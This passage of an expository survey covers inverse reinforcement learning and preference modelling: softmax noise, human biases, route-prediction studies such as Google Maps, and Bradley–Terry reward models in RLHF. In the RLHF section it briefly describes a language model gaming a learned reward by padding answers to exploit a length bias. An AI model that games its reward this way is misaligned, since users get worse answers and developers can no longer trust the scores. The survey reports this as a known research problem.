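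In August 2026, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues reported a small test with a similar result in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated experts with four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained their program on each expert under each of the four assumptions. With little data, the program did best when it assumed that the expert was noisier than they really were. With more data, assuming the correct level mattered more. They concluded that slightly underestimating rationality appears safer than overestimating it. The test used one method in grid worlds, with up to 15 demonstrations, and measured the probability the program gave to the expert's best action rather than the error in the learned reward.

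This is consistent with the theorem that softmax tolerates a wrong noise scale. The theorem assumes unlimited data and allows rewards of any size, so a wrong σ only rescales the inferred rewards. With three trips, or with prior beliefs about how large the rewards are, the observer can't correct the error by rescaling. A wrong scale also matters when a program combines several kinds of feedback, because it determines how much weight the program gives each one.

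### Procrastination and false beliefs

If noise is the wrong description of people's mistakes, the obvious remedy is to model the bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) does this by allowing that people may have false beliefs or discount the future inconsistently, and inferring their preferences, beliefs and biases together.

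Procrastination is a good example. Suppose writing a report costs 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 15 the next day. Under hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, a person might divide anything t days away by 1 + t. Today, the two plans are worth

write today: −6 + 15/2 = 1.5

write tomorrow: −6/2 + 15/3 = 2

So the person puts it off, intending to write it tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same. On the last day before the deadline they can no longer wait, and they write it because 1.5 is better than nothing.

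With the usual constant discount factor, a person who finds the report worth writing will write it immediately. An observer who assumes this and sees nine days of delay will conclude that the person doesn't much want the report done. An observer who knows how the person discounts can work out that the benefit is between 12 and 18, because the person would have written the report on the first day if the benefit were higher, and never if it were lower. But an observer who doesn't know how impatient the person is would need to see other choices to distinguish great impatience and a large benefit from mild impatience and a smaller one.

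A demonstrator's false beliefs can mislead an observer in the same way. If a commuter walks to the station during a train strike, an observer who assumes they knew about the strike has to infer that they wanted to go there for some reason other than catching a train.

### Learning the bias from data

Describing every bias by hand is a lot of work, and psychologists haven't discovered them all. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how the demonstrator plans across many tasks, then used it to infer rewards. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners suggests, this needs further assumptions. In one version, they gave the program the true reward for some of the tasks. In another, they began by assuming that the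 demonstrator was close to optimal.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned so much less accurately than an exact method that the loss outweighed the gain. Chan and colleagues found a much larger benefit when they used exact planning and the correct bias to measure the potential gain. The poor results in 2019 may therefore have been due more to the network than to the idea of learning the planner. Newer networks might plan more accurately, but the method would still need extra assumptions.

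Some later methods, such as the 2026 one by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, do without a full model of the bias.

### People who are still learning

The methods described so far assume that the demonstrator's way of choosing stays the same. But someone new to a film service may watch a few documentaries before realising that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (May 2026) asked what an observer can infer about such a person by seeing only their choices, not how much they enjoyed them.

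What an observer can infer from someone who is still learning depends on how that person learns. Suppose we know only that the person's average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do nearly as well as the person by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one, but can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who always watches thrillers might dislike every other genre or like them all equally, and no amount of data would show which.

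A learner who follows the softmax rule reveals more, because they keep choosing the other options at rates that depend on how good those options seem. Suppose a viewer has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 documentaries. With σ = 1, the observer estimates that a thriller is worth log(60/30) ≈ 0.7 units more than a comedy, and a comedy log(30/10) ≈ 1.1 units more than a documentary. The viewer's early experiments distort these estimates, but those experiments make up a shrinking share of the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved an upper bound on this method's total error. If the learner's own errors shrink fast enough and no option becomes too rare, the average error per choice goes to zero.

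The proof assumes that the observer knows the noise scale, and the limit becomes very loose if the person almost never picks some option. The observer also treats early choices as contamination. A person's first reactions to a new genre might be quite informative, but using them would require a model of how people learn.

### What simulated people leave out

Chan and colleagues explain that they simulated people because experimenters can't choose a real person's biases and have no independent record of what the person wants. They could ask, but people's answers may be biased too. Simulation avoids both problems. Its main weakness is that the program's "correct" model of a simulated person was the same set of equations that had produced the behaviour, and nobody has those equations for a real person.

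Each simulated person also had only one bias, which stayed the same throughout. Real people have several, and laboratory experiments suggest that even the direction of their errors can depend on how the options are described. A 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, cited by Skalse and Abate, found detectable differences between human demonstrations and ones generated with the standard models. Simulations can therefore show that a method would fail if people were short-sighted in a certain way, but not how many people are short-sighted in that way, or whether they would be equally short-sighted in another task.

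Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they teach robots, so that their behaviour reveals more about what they want. A programmer can make a simulated driver do this by changing its planning horizon from 7 to 3, but a person would have to understand the instruction and follow it consistently. If they sometimes forgot, the robot's model of them would again be wrong.

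## Real demonstrators and deployed systems

Researchers can't look up a real person's true reward as they can a simulated driver's, so they usually check whether the inferred reward predicts choices left out of the data used to infer it. Much of this work uses routes, because GPS devices record millions of them and a road map supplies the states and actions.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and at the end of each one the driver chose where to go next. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on high-speed roads and the number of hard left turns, with the same weights for every driver and destination.

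They estimated the weights from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from only their start and end points.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each turn, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

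Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the observed route scores clearly higher than every alternative. Such a reward may not exist when drivers are inconsistent, which helps explain why this method did worse than the two that allow for noise. Learning drivers' preferences, rather than assuming they want the fastest route, raised the share of trips predicted almost completely by about 10 percentage points. Only about 2 of those points depended on which kind of softmax model was used. The same team's companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also inferred a driver's destination from the first part of the trip.

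### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Google did the same thing for most of the world's roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) used a map with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million, all recorded within two weeks. Their baseline was the existing method, which added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time.

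Worldwide, the baseline's best route exactly matched 42.8 percent of drivers' routes, and the best route under the learned reward matched 49.6 percent, which is the 16 percent relative gain that Google reported. The often quoted 24 percent gain is for scooters, mopeds and other two-wheelers. It comes from nine test cities because Google had no worldwide data on these vehicles.

The reward had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them attached to individual road segments. A small neural network valued each segment by features such as travel time, surface and speed limit. A separate number for each segment then raised or lowered that value. In the nine cities, the baseline matched 42.7 percent of car routes, the neural network alone 46.3 percent, and the two parts together 50.3 percent. More than half of the improvement therefore came from numbers that each apply to only one road segment.

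To fit a reward, a program has to repeatedly work out what a driver with the current reward would do. This is quick if the driver is assumed to take the best route, but slow if the driver is assumed to choose noisily, because the program then has to account for every possible route to the destination. Barnes and colleagues combined the two assumptions in a model in which the driver chooses noisily for the next H road segments and follows the best route after that. With H = 0 the model is maximum margin planning, with H = 1 it is Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy IRL.

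H = 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 percent faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan this way, considering many routes nearby and only approximating the rest. But with the full reward, their method was only 0.4 percent more accurate than the next-best IRL method for cars and 0.2 percent for two-wheelers. They called these gains statistically significant using a threshold of p < 0.122, which is much looser than the usual 0.05. The maximum entropy method also had numerical problems when rewards came close to zero, which might be enough to explain such a small gap. Allowing for some noise did matter, since the purely deterministic planner matched only 46.8 percent of car routes with the same reward.

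### What a matched route can show

The Google test does include one useful kind of transfer, between destinations. Every destination creates a slightly different MDP, and a learned policy would need a separate rule for each. Barnes (2023) explains in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the learned reward stays the same and only the destination changes. Google can therefore calculate each road segment's reward once, store it, and search for the best route whenever someone asks for directions.

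However, the test trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips, with the same roads and rules, so a model can predict them without capturing why drivers prefer one road to another. Suppose many drivers avoid a bridge. A negative number attached to the bridge fits their routes equally well whether they dislike its toll, its potholes or its view. If the city abolishes the toll, drivers will come back only in the first case, but the number will stay the same in all three.

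One of Google's own examples shows how little such a reward may have to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the baseline sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it. The model corrected the route by giving that segment a large positive reward. This reward cancels the map's mistake and presumably doesn't reflect a preference for driving past the gate. If someone started locking the gate, the model would keep sending drivers there until Google retrained it.

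Barnes and colleagues also found that rewards learned in one region predicted trips less well in another. They take this as a sign of local preferences, though differences in the roads or in the quality of the map data could have the same effect.

The drivers were also using the app's navigation mode when it recorded their trips, so some of them probably took a route because Google had suggested it. If the app's suggestions at the time resembled the baseline's, this should have raised the baseline's match rate, so the gain may be understated. But it also means that the match rate partly measures how often people follow directions. Barnes reports that the new reward also improved routes in live experiments with users, but gives no figures. A better test of whether the reward carries over to new conditions would be to fit it before a bridge closes and then predict where the traffic goes, as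 McFadden did for San Francisco's new railway.

### Partners who avoid a gamble

In route studies, researchers mostly compare rewards and methods of fitting them. Some robotics experiments instead compare models of how people choose, in tasks where the experimenter sets the payoffs.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared the softmax rule with a version that first transforms payoffs and probabilities as prospect theory does. They asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. Stopping meant a fine for returning the car late, and running a red light meant a $500 ticket. Most people said they would stop, whether the chance of the light turning red was 95 percent or 5 percent. Both models fitted the choices at 95 percent, where stopping was better on average, but only the prospect theory version fitted them at 5 percent, where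 stopping was worse.

In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 percent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The softmax rule, applied to average points, can't predict that people will choose the stable tower more than half the time. But most of the 50 people in an online survey chose it, and laboratory participants chose it in 75 percent of trials. Ten people then each built one tower with a robot using each model. The robot whose model predicted caution got in the way less. Teams finished sooner with it and its arm travelled a shorter distance, and both differences were statistically significant.

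These results are evidence against treating points as utility, but not against expected utility theory. If utility is the square root of points, the stable tower has an expected utility of 4.5 and the unstable one 2.0, so an ordinary risk-averse maximiser builds the stable one too. The prospect theory model also had more parameters, and Kwon and colleagues judged both models by how closely they fitted the choices used to estimate them. They acknowledge that a robot with little data could overfit. The faster teamwork does show that the assumption matters in practice, since a robot that predicts the wrong tower reaches for the wrong cup.

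### Habits in a cooking game

A person who walks to work by the second-best route four days in a row will probably take it on the fifth. If the observer already knows the reward, the softmax rule doesn't predict this, because it gives each action a probability that depends only on the current state, not on past choices.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, proposed that people choose noisily between whole policies instead of between single actions or paths:

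P(π) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

Here β is the rationality coefficient. The observer starts with these probabilities and updates them as the person acts. Suppose two ways around an obstacle are equally good. Under the ordinary rule, the predicted probability of each stays at 50 percent however the person acts. With Laidlaw and Dragan's setting for how consistent people are, seeing someone go right once raises the probability that they will go right next time to 86 percent, and seeing it four times in a row raises it to 95 percent.

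They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The researchers knew the reward, because everyone was trying to deliver as much soup as possible. The task was to predict each player's next action from the previous ones in three kitchens. The ordinary softmax model did no better than guessing at random in any of them. The new model predicted nearly as well as a policy cloned from other people's games in the same kitchen, although it had no human data before the game began.

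The comparison with random guessing is a little unfair to the softmax model. In most time steps the players did nothing, and a model that predicts purposeful activity gets all of these wrong. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these steps out, the softmax model did better, but still worse than the other two. They also found that a robot using the new model cooperated better than one using the softmax rule, though the robot's partner in these tests was a program imitating people.

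The result matters for IRL because the reward was known. If a model of choice can't predict what people do when the observer knows what they want, we have little reason to trust what it infers about people whose goals are unknown. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to recover rewards better as well, but they left that for later work. A habit learned in one kitchen may not carry over to another, and a model that updates within three minutes of play doesn't need to predict whether it will.

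### How far ahead people look

People also plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this into adversarial IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their program learns one reward and several policies, each of which looks ahead a different number of steps. A second network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation.

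In one computer task, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds. In another, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and overtook other cars. The researchers tested each model on maps and traffic scenarios they had held back, and measured how often the action it rated most likely was the one the person took.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
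| One fixed limit | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Limit varies between episodes but not within them | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Limit varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Cloned policy, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

The third row is the fairest comparison for the new method because it has the same policies and number of parameters. Letting foresight vary within an episode raised that row's score by 3 to 4 percentage points. But copying people directly predicted their actions better than any method that learned a reward, and on the motorway a simple rule did as well as copying.

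The order changed when the models played whole episodes. The new method's success rate at crossing differed from the participants' rates by 17.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.0 points for the cloned policy. On the motorway the figures were 11.9 and 14.1. These differences are small, but they fit the general argument for learning rewards, which is that a copying program's small errors can lead it into situations that nobody demonstrated.

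The new and standard methods learned similar rewards, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking. Most of the gain in prediction therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found weak correlations between their measures of foresight and the participants' anxiety and impulsivity. The correlation with anxiety was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task performance.

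The amount of care can differ between parts of a single task too. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who guides a robot arm carrying coffee. Busy keeping the cup upright, the person lets it pass at various distances from a laptop. Ordinary IRL concludes that the laptop doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own rationality coefficient:

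P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(path))

φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The data reveal only the product of β and θ, so neglect looks exactly like indifference. Their robot picks out features that vary a lot between demonstrations, says that it is unsure about them and asks for new demonstrations. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards better than asking at random. The extra information comes from the question, since more demonstrations of the same kind would have left the ambiguity in place.

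### Choosing between two answers

The softmax rule reaches far more people through language models than through robots. Developers show a rater two answers to the same question and record which one the rater prefers. They then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single score, to predict these choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

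P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the softmax rule for two options, with σ fixed at 1 and the score r in place of utility. To fit the scores, developers maximise the probability of all the recorded choices together. That probability is a product with one factor for each comparison. Taking its logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

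loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

Each comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two answers score equally, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A scores higher by log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward, and the model as a local approximation to a complicated process.

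Adding 10 to the scores of all the answers to one question doesn't change any of the probabilities. The scores therefore can't be used to compare answers to different questions, just as the driver's choices at the fork didn't show how much the whole trip was worth.

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, and these answers can differ from the ones the reward model was trained on. Suppose raters tend to pick longer answers because they more often contain what the rater needed. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. This does little harm while longer answers are also more useful, but a language model trained on these scores can raise them by padding its answers, which makes length a poor guide to usefulness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this bias towards length among the method's known problems. Lucas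 saw a similar problem in economic forecasts, where acting on a regularity in past data destroyed it.

### Disagreement, cycles and regret

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around a shared score. Suppose 73 percent of raters want a short answer and 27 percent a long one, and none of them makes a mistake. The fitted gap between the two answers' scores is about 1, the same as if every rater mildly preferred short answers and chose with some error. A language model trained on that score will learn to give everyone the short answer.

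Much real disagreement seems to be of this kind. In 2025 Michael Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements in the preference data they studied to causes such as vague requests and differing tastes in style. More data from the same mixture of raters can't solve the problem, because it only makes the estimate of that mixture more precise. To solve it, a developer has to record who each rater was or how they understood the question.

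The Bradley–Terry model also rules out systematic cycles in preferences. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 84 percent of the time. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

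In 2025, Yifan Zhang and colleagues published a more general model that describes each answer by several numbers and can represent such cycles. They found that it also outperformed the Bradley–Terry model on a standard benchmark for reward models. When preferences form a cycle, however, no answer is best, so the developer needs another rule for deciding what to train towards, such as looking for a mixture of answers to which no rival is preferred more than half the time.

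Regret is a problem mainly when people compare parts of a task. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step, and a person compares two three-step clips. In the first, the robot walks straight towards its goal, and in the second it walks directly away. Both clips add up to −3, so a model based on summed reward predicts an even split. Most people would surely prefer the first, because the second robot has to undo the three steps it wasted. Regret measures how much reward is lost compared with the best behaviour from the same starting point, so it is 0 for the first clip and 6 for the second. In 2022 W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's real comparisons of such clips better than summed reward did.

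For two complete answers to the same question, the difference in regret equals the difference in reward, because the best possible answer is the same for both. The distinction between regret and reward should matter more when raters compare excerpts from the long tasks that language models now carry out as agents.

### Changing the model of comparison

Many recent alternatives keep the softmax link but change another part of the method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) presents a collection of human comparisons and reward models trained on it. Its conventional reward models use a scaled loss that gives strong preferences more weight than slight ones, because earlier work had found that this did better than the plain loss. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) proposes margins that adapt to each comparison, since the plain loss treats a close call like an easy one. Both changes take into account how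 much better the chosen answer was, which the choice alone does not show.

Other researchers want to know why the rater chose a response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a label such as "A is better" doesn't show which quality decided the choice, so a reward model trained on such labels tends to pick up superficial patterns. One approach is to train a reward model that writes a critique before it gives a score. The HelpSteer3 team trained such models too, but succeeded only after switching to a starting model that already reasoned before answering. Models that reason first can still rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025), for example, trains a judge to reason before giving a verdict, but fits the verdicts by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

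*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each answer a probability distribution over scores. It proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case under particular assumptions about those distributions. A more general model will fit the recorded comparisons at least as well, so fit alone is a poor reason to adopt it.

Accuracy on held-back comparisons is better evidence, but it has the same weakness as a matched route. The held-back answers usually come from the same sources as the training answers, while the language model will write answers that score higher than any of them. To find out whether a new reward model helps, a developer has to train a language model with it and ask people to judge the answers.

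### Beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the approach that IRL and preference training share. In their view it rests on four assumptions:

- people roughly maximise a utility function;
- expected utility is the standard of rationality for people and machines;
- an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences;
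- one that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

On the first assumption, they argue that noise can't represent systematic mistakes, and that neither listing the known biases nor learning them from data fully solves the problem. They recommend assuming that people make good use of limited time and memory, which Armstrong and Mindermann doubted anyone could apply in practice. This approach at least predicts which mistakes to expect, such as relying on habit when planning would take too long. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to programs that have since used it to infer people's goals from failed plans. This is some progress, but only in simple settings where the possible goals are known.

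They also doubt that a reward function can represent everything people want. Promises are hard to capture with a reward for each state and action, because whether an action breaks a promise depends on what happened earlier. An engineer can add "has promised" to the state, but only after realising that promises matter, much as an observer has to know the etiquette to make sense of Sen's dinner guest. A utility function over whole histories can account for promises, but it can also fit any behaviour.

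Some options may also be impossible to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure life without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without being indifferent, because an extra $100 for moving wouldn't settle the choice. The softmax rule can imitate such a person with two equal utilities and a large noise scale, so it may forecast the choices of a thousand emigrants well. But it would be a bad basis for advice, because an assistant that relied on it would treat the $100 as a reason to move, when it should tell the person that the choice is hard.

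Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection is that preferences come from reasons. Two people may prefer the same film, one because it is funnier and the other because it is shorter, and then disagree about the next pair of films. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling choice in three stages. A person judges the options by separate values such as humour or honesty, weighs these judgements against each other where possible, and then decides. Language models might supply an approximate understanding of what such values mean.

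Supporters of the reward framework can answer some of these objections. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be described as maximising a reward. Becker would have said that utility can also depend on humour and honesty. Models that use features, such as those of the taxi drivers, already separate one value from another and predict new choices from them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that a list of every preference would give little guidance in a new situation. They also think that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value off against another, and choosing a route is probably one of these.

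For general assistants, they propose replacing preferences as the target with standards for a good assistant that the people affected could agree on. Developers would still have to find out what those standards are and how they apply to a particular answer. If developers ask raters which of two answers meets the standard better, they will again need a model of how people make such judgements and how often those judgements are wrong.
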